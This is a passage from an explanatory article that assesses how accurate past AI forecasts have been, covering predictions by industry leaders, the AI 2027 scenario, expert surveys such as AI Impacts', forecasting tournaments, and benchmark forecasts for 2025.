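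Those figures are a better test of Hinton's advice than of his forecast, which was about how well AI would do the work, not how many people hospitals would employ. A doctor who ignored the advice and began a five-year training in radiology would have qualified in 2021, when the profession was short of staff. By then some AI systems had matched radiologists in studies of single tasks, such as finding breast cancer in mammograms. None could do the whole job, which includes deciding what scan a patient needs and discussing the result with a surgeon. Hinton was partly right about what AI would be able to do, but it didn't have the effect on jobs that he expected.

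### What company leaders said about 2025

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss too. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and the figure could be far higher at an AI company than at a bank. His prediction also depended on adoption, since people may keep writing code that AI could have written. Still, AI agents in 2025 often made mistakes in long programming tasks, so limited capability was probably part of the reason for the miss.

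Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. AI Forecast Ledger again records a miss, which seems harsh because Altman hedged and was largely right about programming. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Outside programming, adoption fell well short of what Altman had suggested, and agents that offered to order a meal or book a trip struggled to attract users.

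Altman has since drawn a similar distinction. In 2023 he had said that jobs were definitely going to disappear. In Sydney in May 2026, he admitted he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He thought he and his colleagues had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic impact.

In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts that named a date, calls this "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. It also records a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, in 2025. None did, but AI may have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have yet to validate the result. If they do, the forecast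 may have been less than a year early.

Company leaders' recent AI forecasts have typically been early by months rather than decades, according to Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters had been too cautious, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

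Todd's rule is to multiply a leader's deadline by between one and three. By this rule, Amodei's 90% would have arrived between September 2025 and September 2026. But Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, and it covers a single period of very fast progress. It would have failed for Simon, who predicted ten years for chess when it took 40. It also works better for what AI can do than for its effects, since Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge, although he also reports his own mistakes.

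Anthropic has made a much bolder forecast, predicting "powerful AI", meaning roughly systems that match Nobel prizewinners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this a chance of about 6%. It credits Anthropic with making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better if Anthropic had also said what should happen along the way, so that people could check the forecast's progress before the deadline.

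### Why the best-known failures are a poor sample

Only one of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger has settled came true: that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The 80% failure rate is not good evidence of how often AI forecasts fail in general, because the site sets out to record "the loudest public predictions", and people who make those tend to expect more dramatic change than other forecasters. Even in a random sample, one success out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

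Memory distorts the record further, because people tend to remember failed forecasts better than correct ones, such as predictions in 2015 that driverless cars would take a while. Suppose experts make 1,000 forecasts and 600 come true. If people remember one failure in ten but only one success in a hundred, they will remember 40 failures and six successes. Only 13% of the forecasts they remember will have come true, although the experts were right 60% of the time.

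The best-known failed predictions may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The quotation still appears on lists of failed predictions, but Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article, which also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as nearly ready to explore the Moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

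Case studies can still be useful, like those of five predictions that Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). But measuring how often forecasters are wrong requires collecting forecasts without knowing or considering how they turned out. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few AI forecasts have been settled so far to tell how well calibrated the forecasting methods are.

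### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) attempted a more complete collection in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance.

About 36% of the predicted dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, made two such predictions. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected such machines in about 1994, 24 years away.

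The usual explanation for forecasts clustering about twenty years ahead is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem important but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering weak evidence for this. They found no support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

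Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for AI, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Many people had taken it to mean that experts have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive. The column used to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert intuition, so some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

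When Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly, 54% of the predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI were that it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The other researchers were also much more likely to expect a wait of over 75 years (23% compared with 8%). Each group made few predictions, but the people who had chosen to work on AGI seem to have been the most optimistic about it.

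The 15 failed predictions in the database are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed was wrong, while a prediction of 2060 couldn't yet have failed. All the failures therefore came from optimists, and would have even if pessimists were just as bad at forecasting. A 2008 forecast that human-level AI was twenty years away might still turn out to be about right.

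Muehlhauser, who examined a version of the same collection, was also cautious because about 70% of its forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search by people with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

### Has AI really gone through repeated waves of hype?

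Muehlhauser checked the common argument that today's promises about AI will disappoint because the field has been through cycles of hype and disappointment. He read histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their original sources. He found only one period, from about 1956 to 1973, when leading researchers commonly suggested that human-level AI might be a few decades away.

Many people doubted these promises even then. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the time, if properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, replied, "how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey, 42% of computer scientists working in or near the field thought human-level AI was more than 50 years off.

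A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to one narrow kind of problem. By 1986, one that helped a computer manufacturer configure its orders was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Investors expected such programs to make money, not to think like people. The search behind the collection found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 discussion in which senior researchers warned their colleagues against promising too much.

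If Muehlhauser is right, the argument from repeated hype is a weak reason to discount later forecasts, because it rests on one clear case of overpromising about human-level AI and another about much more limited software. But his study was short, as he acknowledges, and he finished it in 2016, before most of the recent promises.

### How closely has reality followed "AI 2027"?

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. The scenario describes, often month by month, how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It contains many numbers, so its creators could compare it with events as they happened.

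The forecasters estimate how fast reality has moved compared with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so by this measure reality moved at roughly a third of the scenario's pace. The forecasters combine measures like this one into an overall pace and use it to adjust their dates. The scenario's rapid phase begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, in late 2027.

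The 65% comes from the first grading, in February 2026. Some of the results behind it were:

- The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- It had the leading company's revenue reaching a rate of $18 billion a year. OpenAI's reached about $20 billion.
- Most of the predictions about computing power were on schedule.

The overall figure depends heavily on how one combines the results. The AI Futures Project averaged within each category first. Treating the predictions individually instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the model's central path, but at 66% when compared with the original graph, which contained an error. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's creators said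 the score for how much AI speeds up AI research was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how much it was already helping in early 2025.

The forecasters chose the measures, judged the results and decided how to combine them. They preferred a method that made them look worse, which is a good sign. But they were more generous with predictions that had no numbers, most of which they judged to be on pace. One of these predictions was that companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader complained that the forecasters had never said how often.

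The second grading, in August 2026, was more favourable. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This doesn't show that progress had sped up, because they had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the older predictions about computing power. They also acknowledge some clear failures. The Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in the scenario but hadn't done so in reality, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public cared about AI.

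Outsiders disagree about how accurate *AI 2027* has been. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the leading company is earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Naam, relying on the data from inside OpenAI, thinks the scenario greatly overestimates the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice. Both could be right, since customers may pay a great deal for AI that handles only fairly short tasks.

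The scenario was also faster than some of its creators expected. It described the course of events they considered most likely, in which a milestone can arrive well before the date by which they gave it a 50% chance. Eli Lifland's median forecast for an AI that could outperform the best programmers was 2030, three years later than in the scenario, so he partly predicted that progress would be slower than 100% of the scenario's pace.

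Their forecasts grew more cautious during 2025, and then less so. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. By August it was November 2027.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's November report on Anthropic, that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario (AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, and 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by then was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

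So the same people's forecasts were too fast by their own grading in February and, if METR is right, too slow in August. But the new forecast depends more on METR's report than on anything else. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check the most important evidence that four METR researchers gathered in 11 weeks at Anthropic. If the true speed-up from all causes were at the low end of METR's range, AI's share would be smaller still, and much of the reason for moving the forecast to 2027 would disappear.

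## How accurate were AI researchers' forecasts of specific milestones?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a fairer sample of forecasts than the best-known predictions. Its organisers, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, ask many researchers the same questions and count every answer, including unremarkable ones. They ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, but did not publish the latest results until September 2026.

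The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, reports that 352 researchers replied in 2016, about 21% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. For 2024 the organisers e-mailed 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their staff now publish less. This would tend to make the forecasts too cautious. But Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would have the opposite effect.

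### How the answers become one date

The 2016 survey listed 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as the best human or writing simple Python programs. Some researchers estimated how many years it would take for each to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year, regardless of cost and whether or not any laboratory wanted to.

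The other researchers were given a number of years and asked for a probability, rather than the reverse. The two versions produce different answers, though they should match. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the example of automating a shop assistant's job. Among people asked in 2023 for the year by which this would be as likely as not, about 85% said 2043 or earlier. Among those asked for its probability by 2043, the median answer was only 50%.

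To combine the answers about human-level AI, the organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then average the curves' probabilities for each year. Suppose one researcher gives a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2060, while another gives 10% by 2060 and 50% by 2100. Their average for 2060 is 50%, so the combined forecast is a 50% chance by 2060, though neither researcher gave 2060 as their own 50% date.

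Averaging the years would be useless because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023, respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000.

### How the 2016 forecasts did

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) checked the median forecasts for all 32 milestones. Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about nine to happen by early 2023, and judged that ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

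Levermore also tested whether the experts had generally expected milestones too early or too late. Multiplying every forecast wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. Even adjusting the waits by a factor of 1.2 in either direction made the score worse, so the experts were about right on the overall pace.

The experts were less accurate about which milestones AI would reach. AI reached four of the eight milestones they gave at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. Someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. The four that AI missed among the first eight were all in games and robotics: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry. Most of the six unexpected successes involved language or programming.

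The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts because Levermore rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance of happening within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted their forecast for five and a half years as 10%. He estimates that his simplifications made their score 5–10% worse.

Small changes in judgment also affect the result. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, and two days later changed his verdicts on two milestones. He decided that AI hadn't beaten the best StarCraft players, but that it could explain its moves in a computer game. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because the forecast for that milestone was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The whole correction therefore came from the verdict on explaining moves, which is debatable.

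The history essay milestone was also hard to judge. Levermore counted it as unmet because it required high marks and a history teacher he knew gave a ChatGPT essay five out of nine. Alexander counted it as met in 2023, the year for which the experts had put the chance at 50%. But if Levermore had done the same, his rounding would have made this accurate forecast count as a bad miss, and the overall score would have risen to about 0.24.

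Levermore thought the true number of milestones met could be from seven to 15, because AI companies might have reached some without announcing it, and others might have been feasible although nobody had tried. He also warned that people who forecast accurately over five years won't necessarily do so over 40.

Alexander was more impressed. By his own grading, AI reached six milestones before the dates by which the experts had given them even odds, and was late on six, including those it had not yet reached. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range the experts had been 90% sure of. He called their accuracy "mind-boggling", but changed his mind about how much it meant after looking at the next survey.

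### Why the 2022 survey looks so much worse

AI Impacts repeated almost all the questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which ran between June and August 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. The table compares the dates by which researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached with the dates when Alexander judges that AI reached it. He wrote in 2023, so some of the last column may be out of date.

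| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not yet |
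| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |

In 2022, researchers predicted that AI would be able to write simple Python programs in three years, but it had already been doing so for about a year. Their forecast date for poker was eight years after a program had beaten professional players. Alexander considers whether the researchers took these for trick questions. But within months of the survey, ChatGPT met five other milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

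By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 researchers expected. None arrived later, though none could have been late when he was writing, because the earliest date by which the researchers gave any milestone even odds was 2024. The stronger evidence is that they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived that early. But ChatGPT alone accounts for five of the eight, so this was partly one large surprise counted several times.

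Most of the 2022 respondents were new, but both surveys drew on authors at the same two conferences. Alexander suggests that such people often pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever year they are asked. Suppose researchers always say that a certain problem will take six years, and AI solves it in 2023. The 2016 forecast would be off by one year and the 2022 forecast by five, even though both groups reasoned the same way.

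The dates only partly support this explanation. The forecast for the median milestone moved by three years between the two surveys. It wouldn't have moved if researchers had kept to the same dates, and it would have moved by six years if they had kept predicting the same wait.

The 2016 forecasts were also about right in total because opposite errors cancelled out. Researchers were too optimistic about games and robots and too cautious about language. A good overall score can therefore hide large errors about particular kinds of work, which matter a great deal when judging whether AI will stay confined to simple applications.

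### The 13-year shift and the effect of one word

The survey also asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The organisers call this high-level machine intelligence. In a separate question, they ask when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. These are the dates by which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

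| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

An early summary, *2022 AI expert survey results*, gave 2059 for tasks, but the organisers used 2060 when they later compared the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The forecast date for tasks hardly moved in the six years after 2016, then came forward by 13 years in fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Felton (2024) reports in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* that researchers also brought forward 21 of the 32 shorter-term milestones. The organisers had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, which may have affected the answers, but they describe the participants as similar.

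Three changes between surveys are too few to show that researchers always predict dates that are too late, or that the next survey will bring the date forward again. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The size of the 2023 change is better evidence that researchers had underestimated AI than the direction of all three.

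The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations, which was 69 years in 2023, is much larger than any of these changes. It also makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents build useful but specialised systems and have never thought much about human-level AI, so they make up an answer on the spot. Small changes in wording can then have large effects. The occupations question also follows several questions about particular jobs, which may lead people to consider whether anyone would accept a robot surgeon, even though the question is only about what machines could do. Portfolio reports that the organisers are unsure why the gap is so wide.

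Adamczewski found that news reports used the tasks figure far more often than the occupations figure. He combined the two, using the median of the individual curves instead of the average, and got 2073. He would rather people didn't quote a single year, because it hides how much researchers disagree. By his calculation, a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

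These choices also affect the forecast for 2030. The organisers' 2023 curve for tasks gives machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at everything by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2031, which implies almost 20% by 2030. Adamczewski's combined curve, based on the same survey, doesn't reach 20% until 2048 and gives only a very small chance by 2030.

The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when the organisers published them, and many researchers may now expect faster progress. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when artificial general intelligence would arrive. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. But Cybernews defined it as AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than beating people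 at every task, so the difference between the two polls may not reflect any change of opinion.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The survey's forecast about mathematics may turn out to be one of its worst. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that the median estimate in December 2024 was about 2054. The date for mathematics had therefore moved slightly later, while the date for human-level AI had moved earlier.

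That estimate is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. The combined forecast was that by 2042 machines would outperform people at every task, which must include mathematical research. Both dates could be right if machines surpassed every mathematician but took another 12 years to solve the hardest problems, but it's more likely that the researchers hadn't compared their answers.

Less than two years after the survey, AI companies and mathematicians were claiming results of this kind:

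- In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians haven't validated it, and Todd thinks this could take several years.
- The Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician working with Claude claims to have proved, is another Millennium Prize problem. That proof is also unconfirmed.
- On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical manuscripts, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites as a reason for mathematicians' fears about their profession. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) says that many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

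A proof that passes Lean's check is much more reliable than one that nobody has checked, but someone still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked matches the original problem. A mathematician also has to judge whether the problem was important enough to count as a long-standing one.

The survey gave the Millennium Prize Problems only as an example, so a sound proof of another famous open problem might be enough to disprove the forecast, even if both Millennium Prize claims turn out to be wrong. If one of the 2026 results qualifies, AI reached in less than two years a milestone that the median researcher expected to take about 30.

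Other forecasters didn't expect this either. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a Millennium Prize solution only a 7% chance by December 2027. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040, according to the panel's first report. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

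Todd says he had expected a wider gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having an original idea. Many researchers in the survey may have assumed the same. But the gap may be unusually narrow in mathematics, so the 2026 results, even if they hold up, don't show that researchers are equally wrong about work that is harder to check.

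## How accurate were forecasting tournaments and benchmark forecasts?

People who answer a survey about AI usually lose nothing by being wrong. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers score everyone's answers and often pay the most accurate people, so participants have more reason to look things up and think. Many of the AI questions are about the best score on a benchmark by a certain date, because such questions have a clear answer within a few years.

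### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June for the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

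The miss was this large only because Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, came out on the forecasts' target date. If it had come out a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic. But they had also expected only 21% by June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%.

The contestants may not have tried very hard, since the prize money averaged only about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Even with four more years, they put the chance of a score above 50% at only about one in four.

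The Hypermind forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. They expected a top score of 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. They were close on video recognition, and overestimated progress only on a test of whether image-recognition systems could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU, which he scored a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He did well on both. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, was slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score fell far outside the range they thought likely.

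Steinhardt also concluded that AI experts in a separate tournament had done better than the superforecasters, though his evidence was indirect. The experts had predicted scores for 2024, which weren't known yet, so he judged them by Metaculus's latest forecast for that year. His ranking also included himself and covered only two questions.

Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's experiment as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. They leave out his more favourable view of the experts in the second year. He thinks the experts looked worse at first because he was relying on hallway conversations, whereas people in the tournament had to write down probabilities.

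The outcome also depended on which results counted. The 69.6% excludes a method that scored about ten points higher, because its developers used training data that the rules didn't allow. Within weeks, another system scored 84.3% by writing programs to do its calculations. That didn't count either, because the human contestants can't use calculators. A forecaster who had predicted 84% would therefore have lost points.

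Tournaments may also lack forecasts from the people who know most. One participant skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

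Participants gave a probability for each range of possible values, so Prieto could check where each outcome fell in the combined forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, about half the outcomes should fall above the forecast's midpoint. Prieto found no sign of bias over all 69 questions, but errors in opposite directions had cancelled out, as in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Participants had expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could easily be chance.

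Prieto considers whether AI gets better at tests faster than it affects the world, but doubts that the other questions measured AI's progress well. Some were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. The number of papers that appear in six months depends partly on when conferences are held. So people who overestimated these figures didn't necessarily expect too much of AI.

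The forecasts in this tournament weren't very accurate overall. Someone who treats every allowed answer as equally likely scores zero on Metaculus's scale. The combined forecast averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. Either AI was unusually hard to predict or the participants put in less effort than usual, despite the prizes.

Forecasts for about two years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for less than a year. Forecasts also weren't more accurate on questions with more forecasters, perhaps because even the least popular questions had about 25, which may be enough for most individual errors to cancel out.

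### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants also tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Four of these were about what AI could do. Two used MATH and MMLU again, and another used QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The last was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

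| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters did well, and how much better the experts seem depends on the scoring rule. The experts gave the Olympiad gold medal an 8.6% chance, for a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, for a score of 0.95. Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible, but the experts' probability was nearly four times as high.

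Participants expected far too much from climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

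In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have done better because they understood AI, but perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field, and AI happened to advance quickly.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

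These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for AI benchmarks. Extending a trend is more promising, but it requires choosing which trend.

One open question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. The superforecasters badly underestimated AI in the first four questions, so their 1% is probably too low, but we can't tell from those questions whether 9% is about right.

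### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI's progress in 2025, including the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results in collaboration with the organisers:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
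| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, which isn't scored as a percentage, 0 means the model made no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means it matched a baseline set by human experts.

The median forecasts were much better than those in the 2022 tournament, except on Cybench, where they were off by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations participants gave and suggests two reasons for this error. Some participants judged the tasks to be hard without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

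The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and Epoch AI was puzzled that scores hadn't come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty questions were to blame, but the faulty tests that OpenAI's later audit found affect about 82 of the 500 problems in the full set. If no model could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the forecast would have been too high mainly because of the faulty tests rather than because forecasters overestimated AI. However, different models had together passed 87% of the problems, so some of the faulty tests could apparently be passed.

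The FrontierMath forecast was less remarkable than it looks in the table. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers updated the figures they showed people a few weeks after the survey opened. People who answered late therefore had much less of the rise left to predict. On the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, 22 forecasters reached a combined estimate of 42.4%, which was also very close to the actual result.

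Most participants came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much earlier than researchers in the large surveys did. Those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so high expectations don't seem to explain the group's good forecasts. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well without being right about how or when AI will affect the world.

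Forecasters were less accurate about things other than benchmarks, such as AI companies' revenue. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would go from "medium" to "high" in rating the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it did.

By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the informal predictions it collected about 2025 had overestimated AI. For example, one person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, but the best model listed in the review scored 37.2%. Collections like this overrepresent people with dramatic expectations, so this result doesn't contradict the tournaments, where everyone had to answer the same questions.

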